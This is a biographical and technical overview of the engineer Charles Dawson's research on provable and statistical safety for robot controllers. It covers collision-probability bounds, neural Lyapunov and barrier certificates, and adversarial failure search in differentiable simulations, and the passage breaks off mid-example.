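# Charles Dawson: career and research on provably safe robots

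## Education and first research on safe robot motion, to 2020

Charles Dawson is an engineer who studies how to establish that a robot is safe before anyone relies on it. Dawson completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024, in Chuchu Fan's Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM), and has since moved into energy work. Dawson writes on a personal website that the doctorate was in control theory and machine learning and that the aim now is to use robots "to fight climate change". Dawson adds in a footnote that power grids and buildings are robots too.

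### Proofs, probability bounds and tests

Control theory is the mathematics of steering machines, and a few of its terms recur throughout Dawson's published work. The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and perhaps how fast each one turns. A *controller*, or control policy, is the rule that turns the current state or the sensor readings into an action, such as the torque each motor applies. A *model* is a set of equations that predict the next state from the current state and the action. Mathematical reasoning about a robot relies on a model, so its conclusions hold for the machine only as far as the model fits.

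A proof of safety shows that a robot will never enter a forbidden state, wherever it starts within some region and whatever disturbance the model allows. Often an engineer can prove only an upper bound on the probability of harm, for example that the chance of a collision is at most 1% if the errors follow the assumed distribution. The true risk may be far lower than this bound, but it cannot be higher as long as the assumptions hold.

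A record of passed tests is weaker evidence than a proof. If 1,000 independent trials, drawn from the conditions of real use, all end without a collision, one can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. The trials provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million event and none about untested conditions. Proofs and tests also require different kinds of effort. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don’t have to*, Dawson writes that verification usually requires either mathematical models that are hard to construct or black-box searches that need a great many samples.

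### Harvey Mudd College and MIT

Dawson studied engineering at Harvey Mudd College in California, in the class of 2019. According to the college's *Harvey Mudd Engineer Named Astronaut Scholar*, he won the Astronaut Scholarship for 2017–2018 and was the college's 24th winner. The scholarship is worth up to $10,000 and comes from a foundation that the surviving Mercury astronauts set up in 1984.

As an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd, Dawson did research mainly in physics. He spent the summer of 2016 at Georgetown University on computational studies of active colloidal materials, which can serve as models of bacterial films. Back at Harvey Mudd, he joined the physicist Jim Eckert's Magnetism Lab and measured the magnetic properties of layered metal films a few nanometres thick, which might one day improve hard drives. As a side project, he worked on a flying robot with only two motors, each of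 which had to supply both lift and the torque that keeps the machine pointing the right way.

Dawson told Harvey Mudd College that fundamental research could help with problems "from energy sustainability to space exploration", but only if researchers kept those problems in mind. At the time, he planned to do graduate work on the border of physics and engineering, putting new physics to practical use.

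A fellow student recounts in Harvey Mudd College Magazine (2019) that Dawson led the structures and aerodynamics team, one of five teams in a 25-member student group that aimed to build a rocket that could reach an altitude of 100 km. He also chaired Harvey Mudd College's Honor Board, and in 2019 the college gave him its Outstanding Mudder Award for contributions to the community.

By March 2020 Dawson was at MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, working with Brian Williams in the Model-Based Embedded and Robotic Systems Lab. In 2021 Dawson received a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd NSF Graduate Fellowship Recipients* lists its category as "engineering – artificial intelligence". Fan supervised Dawson's doctorate. In January 2024, near the end of the doctorate, REALM announced that Dawson had won a best presenter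 award at the student conference of MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

### A shape that bounds the risk of collision

The Airbus-funded work in Williams's lab aimed to estimate how likely a robot arm in a given pose is to collide with surrounding objects. Sensors in the arm's joints measure its position accurately, but the cameras that locate those objects are much less reliable. A factory robot may have a perfect 3D model of a forklift but only an imprecise estimate of its location.

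Earlier methods for estimating collision risk tended to model the robot as a point or a sphere, or took between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds to run. A car at 20 metres per second covers two metres in 100 milliseconds. In *Fast Certification of Collision Probability Bounds with Uncertain Convex Obstacles*, Dawson, Hofmann and Williams (2020) aimed to compute a bound for realistic shapes in a fraction of a millisecond that would never understate the risk.

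They use the ε-shadow (epsilon-shadow), an idea from Brian Axelrod, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. An ε-shadow is a shape that contains the whole obstacle with probability 1 − ε. If a shadow with ε = 0.05 does not touch the robot, the obstacle can hit the robot only when part of it lies outside the shadow. This happens with probability 0.05, so the risk of collision is at most 5%.

The obstacle's true position differs from its expected position by an unknown error d. Dawson and the others assume that d follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the error tends to be in each direction. The errors that satisfy dᵀΣ⁻¹d ≤ c fill an ellipsoid, and the chi-squared distribution gives the value of c for which the ellipsoid contains d with probability 1 − ε. In three dimensions, with ε = 0.05, c is about 7.8. If the standard deviation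 is 10 cm in every direction, the ellipsoid is a ball with a radius of about 28 cm. The shadow is the region the forklift covers when it is shifted from its expected position by every displacement in that ball.

The algorithm is fast because its shadows are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a shadow stays inside it. Sweeping a convex obstacle through an ellipsoid gives another convex shape, and standard collision-checking software handles convex shapes very fast, taking about 0.4 microseconds per check in this case. The shadows of Axelrod and colleagues, who modelled the obstacle's faces as uncertain, were not convex in general. Because each check is so fast, the algorithm can search for ε by trial. It tries a value, shrinks the shadow if it hits the robot, enlarges it if it does not, and halves the remaining interval each time. Twenty halvings determine ε to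 about one part in a million.

The resulting bound is safe but overestimates the risk, because it counts every large error as a collision, even one that carries the obstacle away from the robot. Dawson and his coauthors therefore add a second, one-sided shadow. Once the first shadow touches the robot, at risk ε₁, the algorithm expands only the half that points away from the contact. It stops when that half touches another part of the robot or the search reaches its limit. The risk value at that point, ε₂, is never larger than ε₁.

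A Gaussian is symmetric, so half of all errors point towards the robot's side and half point away. If ε₁ = 0.04 and ε₂ = 0.01, the shadow captures 96% of the errors on the near side, which contributes 0.96/2 = 0.48 to the probability of safety, and 99% on the far side, which contributes 0.495. The total is 0.975, so the risk is at most 0.025. In general, the bound on the risk is (ε₁ + ε₂)/2. Since ε₂ cannot be negative, the second search can at best halve the first bound. The published proof has ε in places where it should be 1 − ε, but the result still holds.

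In the main test, which simulated an arm among three obstacles, the single shadow gave an upper bound of 0.161 on the probability of collision and took 91 microseconds per obstacle. The pair gave a tighter bound of 0.081 but took 158 microseconds. Dawson and colleagues estimated the true probability at 0.012 from a million random trials, so even the better bound was nearly seven times the true probability. The relative error grew as the true risk shrank, which is a drawback because low risks are the ones that matter when a robot works beside people.

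### Limiting the risk of a whole path

A bound for one pose can tell a robot when to stop. To plan a movement, software also needs to know which way to turn the joints so that the risk falls. Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles*, derived this from the same geometry. When the largest possible shadow touches the robot, one ellipsoid makes the contact. If x is the vector from the centre of that ellipsoid to the point of contact, then

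ε = 1 − φ(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

where φ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution. Differentiating this formula shows how ε responds when the contact point moves a little. The robot's Jacobian, a matrix that standard software supplies, converts small turns of the joints into movements of that point. The product of the two is the gradient of the risk bound with respect to the joint angles. For the two-part shadow, the gradient is the average of the gradients of ε₁ and ε₂. A risk estimate from random sampling offers no such gradient so easily.

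The user sets a limit Δ on the risk of the whole path. The planner then chooses the joint angles and a risk allowance for each time step, aiming to keep the movements small. At each step, the bounds for all the obstacles must add up to no more than that step's allowance, and the allowances together must not exceed Δ. The planner can therefore allow most of the risk where the arm squeezes past one shelf and almost none elsewhere. Because the constraints are curved, the solver replaces them with straight-line approximations around the current path, solves the easier problem, and repeats until the path meets the original constraints. Dawson and the others named the method SCORA, for sequential convex optimization with risk allocation.

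They tested it in two simulated scenes, the second a pick-and-place task, with standard deviations of 7 to 30 cm in the obstacles' positions. They compared it with a planner that ignores uncertainty and with iterative risk allocation (IRA), a sampling-based method from earlier work involving Jasour, Hofmann and Williams. IRA dealt with errors in the robot's own position, so the team adapted it to handle uncertainty in the obstacles' positions.

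| Scene and risk limit | Planner | Running time (s) | Path length (radians) | Measured collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene, 1% | Ignores uncertainty | 0.005 | 2.35 | 59.16% |
| | IRA | 0.480 | 2.65 | 20.85% |
| | SCORA | 0.195 | 4.56 | 0.48% |
| Pick-and-place, 10% | Ignores uncertainty | 0.154 | 7.21 | 18.87% |
| | IRA | 2.202 | 7.22 | 9.22% |
| | SCORA | 0.358 | 7.72 | 1.65% |

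The first scene shows the advantage of a bound over an estimate. Under a 1% limit on collision risk, IRA converged on a path that hit something in a fifth of the trials, because its samples could not measure small probabilities accurately. SCORA stayed within the limit, but its path was nearly twice as long as the one planned without considering uncertainty. In the second scene, SCORA's path was only 7% longer.

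SCORA was also more cautious than it had to be, with a risk of 1.65% when the user had allowed 10%. This gap comes partly from the shadows and partly from adding up the risk at each time step. If an obstacle is stationary but its position is uncertain, a sum over 17 time steps can count the same position error 17 times.

"Provably safe" in the title therefore means a proven bound on probability. The proof assumes that the robot and the obstacles are convex or divide into convex pieces, which most shapes do at least approximately. It also assumes that the robot follows the plan exactly, and that errors affect an obstacle's position but not its orientation and are Gaussian with a covariance given to the planner. As written, the constraints apply only at the time steps, 10 in one scene and 17 in the other, so the theorem does not cover the motion in between.

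### Adding the robot's own errors

The same four researchers later dropped the assumption that the robot follows its plan exactly. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) models the executed path as varying around the planned one, again with Gaussian errors. ("DOF" stands for degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a robot can move.) The new version of SCORA splits the risk budget into two parts. One part, δ, covers collisions due to errors in obstacle positions. The other, γ, is the chance that the robot strays onto a path whose obstacle risk exceeds δ. The total risk is then at most γ + δ, and the planner sets the split.

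The planner calculates γ by treating the risk as a linear function of the tracking error, which is only approximately true. The inequality is exact, but because the value of γ is approximate, the finished plan lacks the firm guarantee of the 2020 method.

In one test, a simulated car had to park between two others with a risk limit of 20%. The team chose this loose limit because the rival planner, p-Chekov, failed to converge with anything stricter. SCORA's path collided in 15.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 22.8% for the 2020 method, which ignores tracking error. A version of p-Chekov that the team had extended to cover both kinds of error collided in 59.1%, although its output indicated that the path met the limit. SCORA took 5.2 seconds to plan, which is longer than the roughly one second that Dawson and colleagues consider the threshold for real-time planning.

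The second robot was an arm on a moving base, with ten degrees of freedom and a risk limit of 5%. SCORA took 0.2 seconds, and its measured risk was 0.7%. The 2020 method took 0.1 seconds and had a measured risk of 5.1%, too close to 5% to tell apart in 1,000 trials. Neither version of p-Chekov finished within 200 seconds. Its sampling scheme uses three points per degree of freedom, so this robot needed 3¹⁰, or 59,049, collision checks for each round of risk allocation. The safer path raised the planner's cost function from 1.97 to 2.21, an increase of about 12%, which the paper's text misstates as 0.12%.

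All these results come from simulations that drew their errors from the same Gaussian distributions the planner assumed, so they test the geometry and the approximations but not whether real errors are Gaussian. The 2023 paper opens with a person at an intersection who might turn left or right. That person has two likely positions, but a Gaussian would put its single peak midway between them. The planner also needs to know the size of the tracking error in advance, which depends on the controller that this line of work took as given.

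## Learned certificates with Chuchu Fan and Sicun Gao, 2021–2023

SCORA planned paths for a robot whose controller already existed. From 2021, Dawson tried to design the controller together with a proof of its safety. The proof uses a *certificate*, a function of the state that shows a controller is safe or stable if the function meets certain conditions everywhere. Dawson and his coauthors used neural networks as certificates and trained them on sampled states.

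Chuchu Fan, his doctoral supervisor, had already trained such networks for hard control problems. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey published in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in 2023, cites Fan's earlier work with others on drones flying through propeller wash and on safe movement in groups of more than 1,000 robots. Sicun Gao, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, brought expertise in verification, which means checking that a property holds for every state in a region, not just sampled ones. Gao had co-written dReal, a program that looks for real numbers satisfying a set of nonlinear formulas and can prove that none exist.

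### Three kinds of certificate

A *Lyapunov function* V certifies that a system is stable. It resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. V must be zero at the goal and positive at every other state, and it must never rise as the system moves (dV/dt ≤ 0). If V strictly falls everywhere except at the goal, the system converges to the goal.

A *barrier function* h certifies safety. It is zero or negative inside a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and positive outside that region. As the system moves, h must satisfy dh/dt ≤ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a multiple of h. On the edge of the region h is zero, so h cannot increase there and the system cannot leave.

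Suppose a robot moves along a line at speed u and must stay below x = 1. With h = x − 1, the rule dh/dt ≤ −h becomes u ≤ 1 − x, because h changes at the same rate as x. At x = 0.8 the robot may advance at no more than 0.2, so a safety filter reduces a requested speed of 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves a requested speed of 0.1 unchanged. If the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, the remaining gap shrinks as e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero. On a real robot, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the permitted action closest to the requested one.

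A *contraction metric*, which certifies tracking, measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories and may weight some directions more heavily than others. If the controller makes this distance shrink exponentially from every state, the robot will converge to any path it can physically follow. Bounded disturbances then cause only a bounded tracking error, so the metric can give a worst-case value for the error that SCORA's later version had to assume.

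### Training on samples

The theory of Lyapunov functions is more than a century old, but engineers long lacked a general way to find one. For a linear system, they can solve a matrix equation. For systems with polynomial equations, they can use sum-of-squares programming to search for polynomial certificates, but the computation required grows steeply with the degree of the polynomials. The method also tends to have numerical problems when engineers search for a controller and a certificate at once.

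A neural network can take many more shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree. To train one as a certificate, the engineer first draws a large random sample of states and writes each condition in the form c(x) ≤ 0, so that a positive value measures how badly state x breaks it. For the robot on the line, c is dh/dt + h. The penalty for N samples is

(1/N) Σ max(c(xⱼ), 0),

summed over the conditions with a weight for each. A state with c = 0.3 adds 0.3 to the sum, and a state with c = −0.3 adds nothing. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. If the controller is also a network, the same penalty can train both. Nobody has to label the data, because the equations of the system supply the penalty.

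Zero penalty means that the sampled states meet the conditions, but the theorems require all states to meet them, including the infinitely many between samples. For one car model with seven state variables, Dawson's team used 125,000 samples. A regular grid of that many points would have only about five along each axis. The network may break a condition between samples, and the theorem would no longer cover a car that passed through those states.

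In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020, first presented in 2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao dealt with the gaps by adding a second program. According to the survey, they were also the first to propose learning a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The first program, the learner, trains both. The second, the falsifier, then uses dReal to search the whole region for a state that breaks the conditions. Any such state is added to the training set, and the learner trains again. The falsifier can report a violation that doesn't exist, because dReal tolerates a small numerical error, but it cannot miss a real one. When it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region, apart from a small ball around the goal that the researchers excluded for numerical reasons.

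They tried this on four systems with two to six state variables. The regions from which the controller provably brings the system back to its goal were 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard method that treats the system as linear. Two of the four proofs hold only for slightly relaxed conditions, which Chang and the others used to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The falsifier also took much longer on the harder systems, over 700 times as long on a two-link balancing robot as on a pendulum. Even so, others adopted the approach. *PolarNet* (2026), which proposes a new type of network for Lyapunov functions, describes learning the controller and the certificate together as the common scheme in the field.

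### A controller for uncertain models

A certificate trained for a drone of one mass may fail once the drone picks up a parcel. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, a 2021 Conference on Robot Learning paper, Dawson, Qin and colleagues, including Fan and Gao, sought a certificate that would cover a range of models. They also wanted it to cover both safety and stability, because a robot with a separate certificate for each gets stuck when no action satisfies both.

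Their function V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It is at most c in the safe states and greater than c in the unsafe ones. At every state except the goal, some action must make V fall at a rate of at least λV, where λ is a positive constant. If a robot starts in a safe state and always takes such an action, V starts at or below c and only falls, so the robot never enters an unsafe state, and it ends up at the goal.

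To allow for an uncertain payload, the team required a single action that works for both the lightest and heaviest versions of the drone. The drone's equations and the rate of change of V both depend linearly on 1/mass, so if that rate is below its limit at the two extremes, it is below the limit for every payload in between. This approach leaves some steady error near the goal, because no single action holds the robot exactly still for every version of the model.

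Training produced two networks, V and a controller, each typically with two hidden layers of 48 or 64 units. The controller network was mainly there to show that a suitable action exists. When running, the robot used V and a filter like the one on the line, which picked the permitted action closest to the one chosen by a simple reference controller.

The team simulated seven tasks and compared their method with robust model-predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Robust MPC also allows for the worst disturbance. The table gives the results for MPC with 0.1 seconds between actions.

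| Task (number of state variables) | Measure | Learned controller | Robust MPC | Time per action, learned / MPC (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, simple model (5) | Largest tracking error | 0.75 | 1.51 | 10.4 / 194.6 |
| Car with sideslip (7) | Largest tracking error | 1.03 | 0.16 | 9.6 / 336.5 |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering (9) | Safety rate | 100% | 100% | 9.7 / 316.2 |
| Drone near the ground (6) | Safety rate | 100% | 100% | 13.1 / 247.2 |
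| Segway ducking under an obstacle (4) | Safety rate | 100% | 21% | 4.4 / 214.8 |
| 2D quadrotor among obstacles (6) | Reached goal without collision | 83% | 53% | 18.6 / 276.9 |
| Satellite rendezvous (4) | Safety rate | 100% | 39% | 8.2 / 187.3 |

The clearest result is that the learned controller was 15 to 49 times as fast as MPC, because V condenses the long-term consequences of an action into a condition on the present moment. For the car with sideslip, it solved a problem with two variables and two constraints at each step, while MPC solved one with 35 variables and 23 constraints. In all seven tasks, MPC needed more than 0.1 seconds to choose an action meant to last 0.1 seconds. The team ran the simulation slower than real time to let MPC finish, so the table overstates how well it would perform in real time. With 0.25 seconds between actions, MPC's tracking errors for the two cars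 rose to 12.4 and 18.2.

The safety comparison is less conclusive. This version of MPC could handle only linear models, so the team gave it a linear approximation of each machine. Its 21% result with the Segway is therefore weak evidence about MPC methods that use the full nonlinear equations. Where the linear approximation was good, MPC was often more precise, as with the second car. The 3D quadrotor also finished nearer its goal under MPC, with an error of 0.10 against 0.46.

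Dawson and colleagues also did not prove that their networks were valid certificates, writing that they "do not claim to have exhaustively verified" them. On a two-dimensional slice through the quadrotor's nine-dimensional state space, the largest violation they found was about 0.0002, and for the simpler car it was 0.0225. They appealed to a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions", under which small, scattered violations may cause only a temporary overshoot, but they did not show that their networks met its requirements. A valid certificate guarantees that the robot reaches its goal safely, so the 83% for the 2D quadrotor suggests that its network was not a valid certificate.

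### Safety from lidar readings

A barrier function defined on a robot's position in effect memorises where the obstacles are, and it becomes useless when they move. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, defined theirs on what the robot senses. The sensor was a lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures where each one first meets a surface. Their barrier function is

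h = (learned term) − (distance to the nearest obstacle) + (safety margin).

Without the learned term, h is positive exactly when an obstacle is closer than the margin. Training adjusts the learned term so that the robot always has an action that obeys the barrier rule. A second network, a Lyapunov function of the distance and direction to the goal, guides the robot toward the goal.

In this method, called LOCUS, the controller predicts the result of each possible action before choosing one. It shifts and rotates the current lidar scan to match the movement, then evaluates both functions on the predicted scan. Sometimes no safe action makes progress towards the goal, for example when the robot has driven into a U-shaped trap. The controller then ignores the Lyapunov function and follows the obstacle, still obeying the barrier rule, until it reaches a point where the Lyapunov function is lower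 than where it got stuck. Dawson and his co-authors proved that this switching eventually brings the robot to its goal, provided that both certificates are valid and a safe path exists.

They trained LOCUS in a single simulated environment with eight randomly placed obstacles and tested it in 500 new ones. It had no collisions and reached the goal within ten seconds in 93.2% of trials. An MPC planner collided in two trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and reached the goal in 90.4%. It took 102 milliseconds per action, compared with 18 for LOCUS. With no collisions in 500 trials, LOCUS's true collision rate in such environments is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, did worse than LOCUS at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. So did a certificate defined on the robot's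 position, which supports using sensor readings instead.

The team also ran LOCUS on a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot. The robot got out of a trap and avoided an obstacle that someone threw into its path, although its lidar updated only five times a second while the controller acted ten times a second. When the robot used its built-in mapping and planning software instead, it got stuck when the new object appeared and freed itself only after turning on the spot to rebuild its map.

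The proof does not account for sensor noise, and it assumes that no obstacle has spikes thin enough to fit between two beams. The predicted scan is approximate because movement can reveal hidden surfaces. To check the certificates, Dawson and colleagues sampled 100,000 states and found a safe action at every one, which they conceded "falls short of a formal proof". The result implies, again with 95% confidence, that violations fill less than about 0.003% of the sampled space. But robots do not visit states at random, so even a tiny region of violations matters if it lies somewhere they often pass through, such as a doorway.

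### The survey's framework and its limits

In the survey, Dawson, Gao and Fan treat all these methods as ways to search a family of functions for one that satisfies every condition at every state. The family is polynomials in older methods and neural networks in newer ones. The survey describes three ways to learn a controller together with its certificate. The controller can be trained to imitate an expert, such as an MPC planner that is too slow to run on board. It can be trained to maximize a reward, as in reinforcement learning, with an added penalty for violating the certificate's conditions. It can also be trained using that penalty alone.

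The authors published code for their examples as neural_clbf. The examples include a Lyapunov function for a pendulum, a barrier function for a satellite that must stay between a minimum and maximum distance from another, and a contraction metric for a ground vehicle that imitates an MPC planner.

They describe three methods of verification. The least demanding is to check many random states, require the conditions to hold with some margin, and infer statistically that they probably hold elsewhere. The resulting bounds tend to be loose and leave some probability of error.

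Another method uses a bound on how fast each condition's value can change, known as its Lipschitz constant. Suppose c changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the engineer checks points 0.1 apart along a line. Every state between them is within 0.05 of a checked point, so c can be at most 0.1 higher there than at that point. If c is −0.1 or lower at every checked point, it cannot exceed zero anywhere between them. This is a proof, but the number of points required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per axis, a system with six variables requires a trillion points.

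The remaining method is the loop that Gao and his coauthors used in 2019, in which a solver searches for counterexamples during training. The loop improves the network and gives a proof, but its running time typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The survey cites demonstrations on 16 neurons with one type of solver and up to 30 with another, and concludes that no effective method yet worked beyond about 100. Its own pendulum example has 128 neurons in its hidden layers, and its satellite example has 512. The abstract's description of certificates as "concise, data-driven proofs" was therefore an aspiration for these networks.

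Dawson and colleagues saw "great promise" in the approach and expected more roboticists to adopt it. They also acknowledged other weaknesses, including that nobody could predict how much data a certificate needs and that existing methods for teams of robots assumed all the robots were identical. They argued that an unverified certificate is still useful because it can guide training, and because a monitor can track its value during operation and switch the robot to a fail-safe mode if the value changes in a way that breaks the rule. That is a sensible precaution for a ground robot that can stop, but it helps less with a drone, which needs a fail-safe mode that is safe in mid-air.

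### Verification since the survey

Researchers have since passed the 100-neuron mark in some cases. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. On each piece, it replaces the network, its gradient and the system's equations with straight-line upper and lower bounds, which are quick to check. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program cuts the piece in two at its longest edge and tries again.

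They applied this to six benchmark problems, among them a cart balancing a pole. The largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The program verified it completely in 145 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while dReal ran out of time. For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, the program took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. Dawson's 2021 certificates for the two cars also had two layers of 64 neurons, of the same type, so their size alone would no longer rule out verification. However, Vertovec and colleagues tested networks they had trained themselves, not Dawson's.

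Progress with Lyapunov functions looks slower. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a method that verified an 80-neuron Lyapunov network in 1,519 seconds (about 25 minutes). α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose network verifier, had neither proved nor disproved any of the required properties after two hours. On a 50-neuron network for a bilinear oscillator, it proved one condition in full and another on seven of eight parts of the space before time ran out. Control engineers are nonetheless adopting α,β-CROWN, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using it to check learned Lyapunov functions.

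The conditions themselves may be part of the difficulty. Vertovec and colleagues found that their program had to subdivide most finely where a condition was only just satisfied. For a Lyapunov function, this always happens near the goal, where the function and its rate of change both approach zero.

Verification time depends on the system as well as the network, so an engineer cannot predict from the neuron count alone whether a verification will finish. Another of Vertovec and colleagues' networks with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and more than three million pieces to verify, compared with 1.7 seconds and 1,432 pieces for the fastest.

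## Robot design and the search for failures, 2022–2024

The certificates described in the previous section could prove a controller safe only if a verifier could handle the neural networks involved, and in 2022 few verifiers could handle more than about 100 neurons. From that year Dawson also pursued a weaker kind of evidence that applies to many more machines. The idea was to simulate the whole robot, search for conditions that make it fail, and change the design until those conditions no longer cause failures.

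Dawson's motives in the 2024 thesis include the effort needed to build models or run black-box searches, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Dawson also writes that existing methods give designers little help in fixing the failures they uncover. In response, the thesis presents three methods that Dawson developed with Fan, and a fourth for diagnosing failures from real data such as airline schedules.

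### Simulations that compute gradients

An ordinary simulation of a car braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² returns a stopping distance of 25 metres. A *differentiable simulation* also returns the rate at which that distance changes with each input. The distance falls by about 3.1 metres per extra m/s² of braking, so braking at 8.1 m/s² instead of 8 shortens it by about 31 cm.

For a car, school calculus gives the same answer, but a robot's simulation may run thousands of steps of code, and no one can write the result as a single formula. Dawson and Fan therefore wrote their simulators in JAX, a Python library that records every elementary operation and applies the chain rule backwards through them. The older method is to nudge each parameter up and down, rerunning the simulation each time. With 454 parameters, that takes 908 runs for a single gradient, while JAX needs one run and one backward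 pass.

A designer can improve a design by following the gradient downhill over the quantities they control, and search for failures by following it uphill over quantities that nobody controls, such as wind or friction.

### Optimising a whole design

Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, began with the downhill direction. Call the design x, the uncontrolled conditions y, and the cost of a simulated run J(x, y). Their program looks for the design that minimises

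E[J] + λ Var[J],

the average cost over random conditions plus a penalty for variation. If one design always costs 1 and another costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, both average 1. With λ = 0.1, the value Dawson and Fan used, the second scores 1.1 and loses.

In their first case study, a wheeled robot had to pass between two obstacles, estimating its position from its heading and its distance to two radio-style beacons. The program chose the beacons' positions and two controller settings, accounting for how errors in the position estimate affect the steering and vice versa. The optimisation took three and a half minutes on a laptop and improved performance 8.4-fold in simulation. In a test on a real TurtleBot, with beacon readings emulated from other sensors, the robot stopped about 10 cm from its target with the initial design and within 5 cm with the optimised one.

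In the second case, two robots pushed a box to a chosen position. The design had 454 parameters, most of them in a neural network that planned the robots' paths. Optimisation took 45 minutes and improved performance by 44%. Automatic differentiation was nearly 19 times as fast as the nudging method here, but it cut the time by only 32% on the beacon problem, which had six parameters. The variance penalty helped on the beacon problem but made no clear difference on the box problem.

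The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a statistical check, which is much weaker than a certificate in the sense of the previous section. For the beacon design, Dawson and Fan ran 1,000 batches of 1,000 simulations and kept the largest position error from each batch. Extreme value theory says that such maxima, for large batches, tend to follow a distribution of the form

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

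where G(z) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most z. The shape parameter ξ matters most. If it is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the worst case. With μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.2, for example, the ceiling is 1.5. If ξ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

The cautious estimate of ξ for the beacon design was 0.059, so Dawson and Fan could not conclude that the error had a limit, and instead gave a high-confidence bound of 0.21 metres. They fitted the curve to batches of 1,000 runs, so the worst run in a batch will probably stay under this bound, but a robot that makes a million trips may well exceed it. A similar check of how strongly friction affects the box-pushing robots also gave a positive ξ.

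The fitted curves agreed well with further simulated data. But the curves are extrapolated from ordinary runs, which may show no sign of a failure with a separate, rare cause. Even a million random simulations have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. Dawson and Fan acknowledged that rare events would require many samples and suggested adversarial testing as one way to avoid this.

### A planner against an adversary

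Dawson and Fan tried that method in a second 2022 paper, *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, to plan how one satellite should approach another. The chaser satellite eventually had to come within 0.1 metres of its target, but had to stay at least 2 metres away until its speed was below 0.1 m/s. A harder mission also required it to first spend ten seconds between 2 and 3 metres from the target.

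Signal temporal logic can express such rules exactly, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". It also gives each run a margin. If the chaser's closest approach is 0.04 metres, it meets the 0.1-metre rule with a margin of 0.06 metres. When two rules must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. Taking a minimum creates corners where the gradient jumps, so the program replaces min(a, b) with the smooth approximation −(1/k) log(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)), which approaches the true minimum as k grows.

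The method then alternates between two searches:

1. The planner starts with eight random sets of conditions (here, the chaser's initial position and velocity) and finds the plan with the best average result over them.
2. The adversary holds that plan fixed and follows the gradient to the conditions that hurt it most.
3. The program adds those conditions to the planner's set and returns to the first step, stopping when the adversary repeats itself or after ten rounds.

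Dawson and Fan compared this with a planner that used 64 random conditions and no adversary, and with mixed-integer programming, which can in principle guarantee the best plan. They ran 50 trials of each method per mission.

| Mission | Method | Trials without a robust plan | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | Planner and adversary | 3 | 53.7 s |
| | 64 random conditions | 14 | 114.3 s |
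| Loiter, then rendezvous | Planner and adversary | 4 | 194.2 s |
| | 64 random conditions | 17 | More than twice as long |

The adversary usually added only two examples to the original eight, so a few well-chosen conditions helped more than dozens of random ones. Mixed-integer programming could not finish any problem within an hour. It had no workable plan in 16 trials when stopped after 500 seconds on the first mission, and in 34 trials when stopped after 1,000 seconds on the second, even though it did not have to allow for varied starting conditions.

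Both searches gain this speed by being local, so the adversary may find moderately harmful conditions and miss much worse ones. A plan that withstands the adversary has been tested only against the conditions it found. The alternation between the two searches also does not always converge. Dawson and Fan acknowledged that the method was not complete, meaning that it can fail to find a plan that exists, and hoped to combine it with exhaustive checking later.

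### Sampling failures and repairs

An adversary that returns one worst case per round also tells a designer little about the other ways a system can fail. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, replaced the search for a maximum with sampling from a probability distribution. Let p₀(y) be the prior probability density of the conditions, estimated from historical data or set by the engineer. The distribution of failures for a given design x is

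p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y) exp(J(x, y)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Conditions receive more weight if they are likely, and exponentially more if they are costly. Repairs have a matching distribution. Given n predicted failures y₁ to yₙ,

p(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p₀(x) exp(−[J(x, y₁) + … + J(x, yₙ)]/n),

where p₀(x) rules out designs that the engineer considers infeasible. The minus sign now favours designs with a low average cost over the predicted failures. Fan described the two problems to MIT News as two sides of a coin.

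To see how this differs from a worst-case search, suppose a drone is flying between two buildings, one to the east and one to the west. A gust from either direction blows it into the opposite building.

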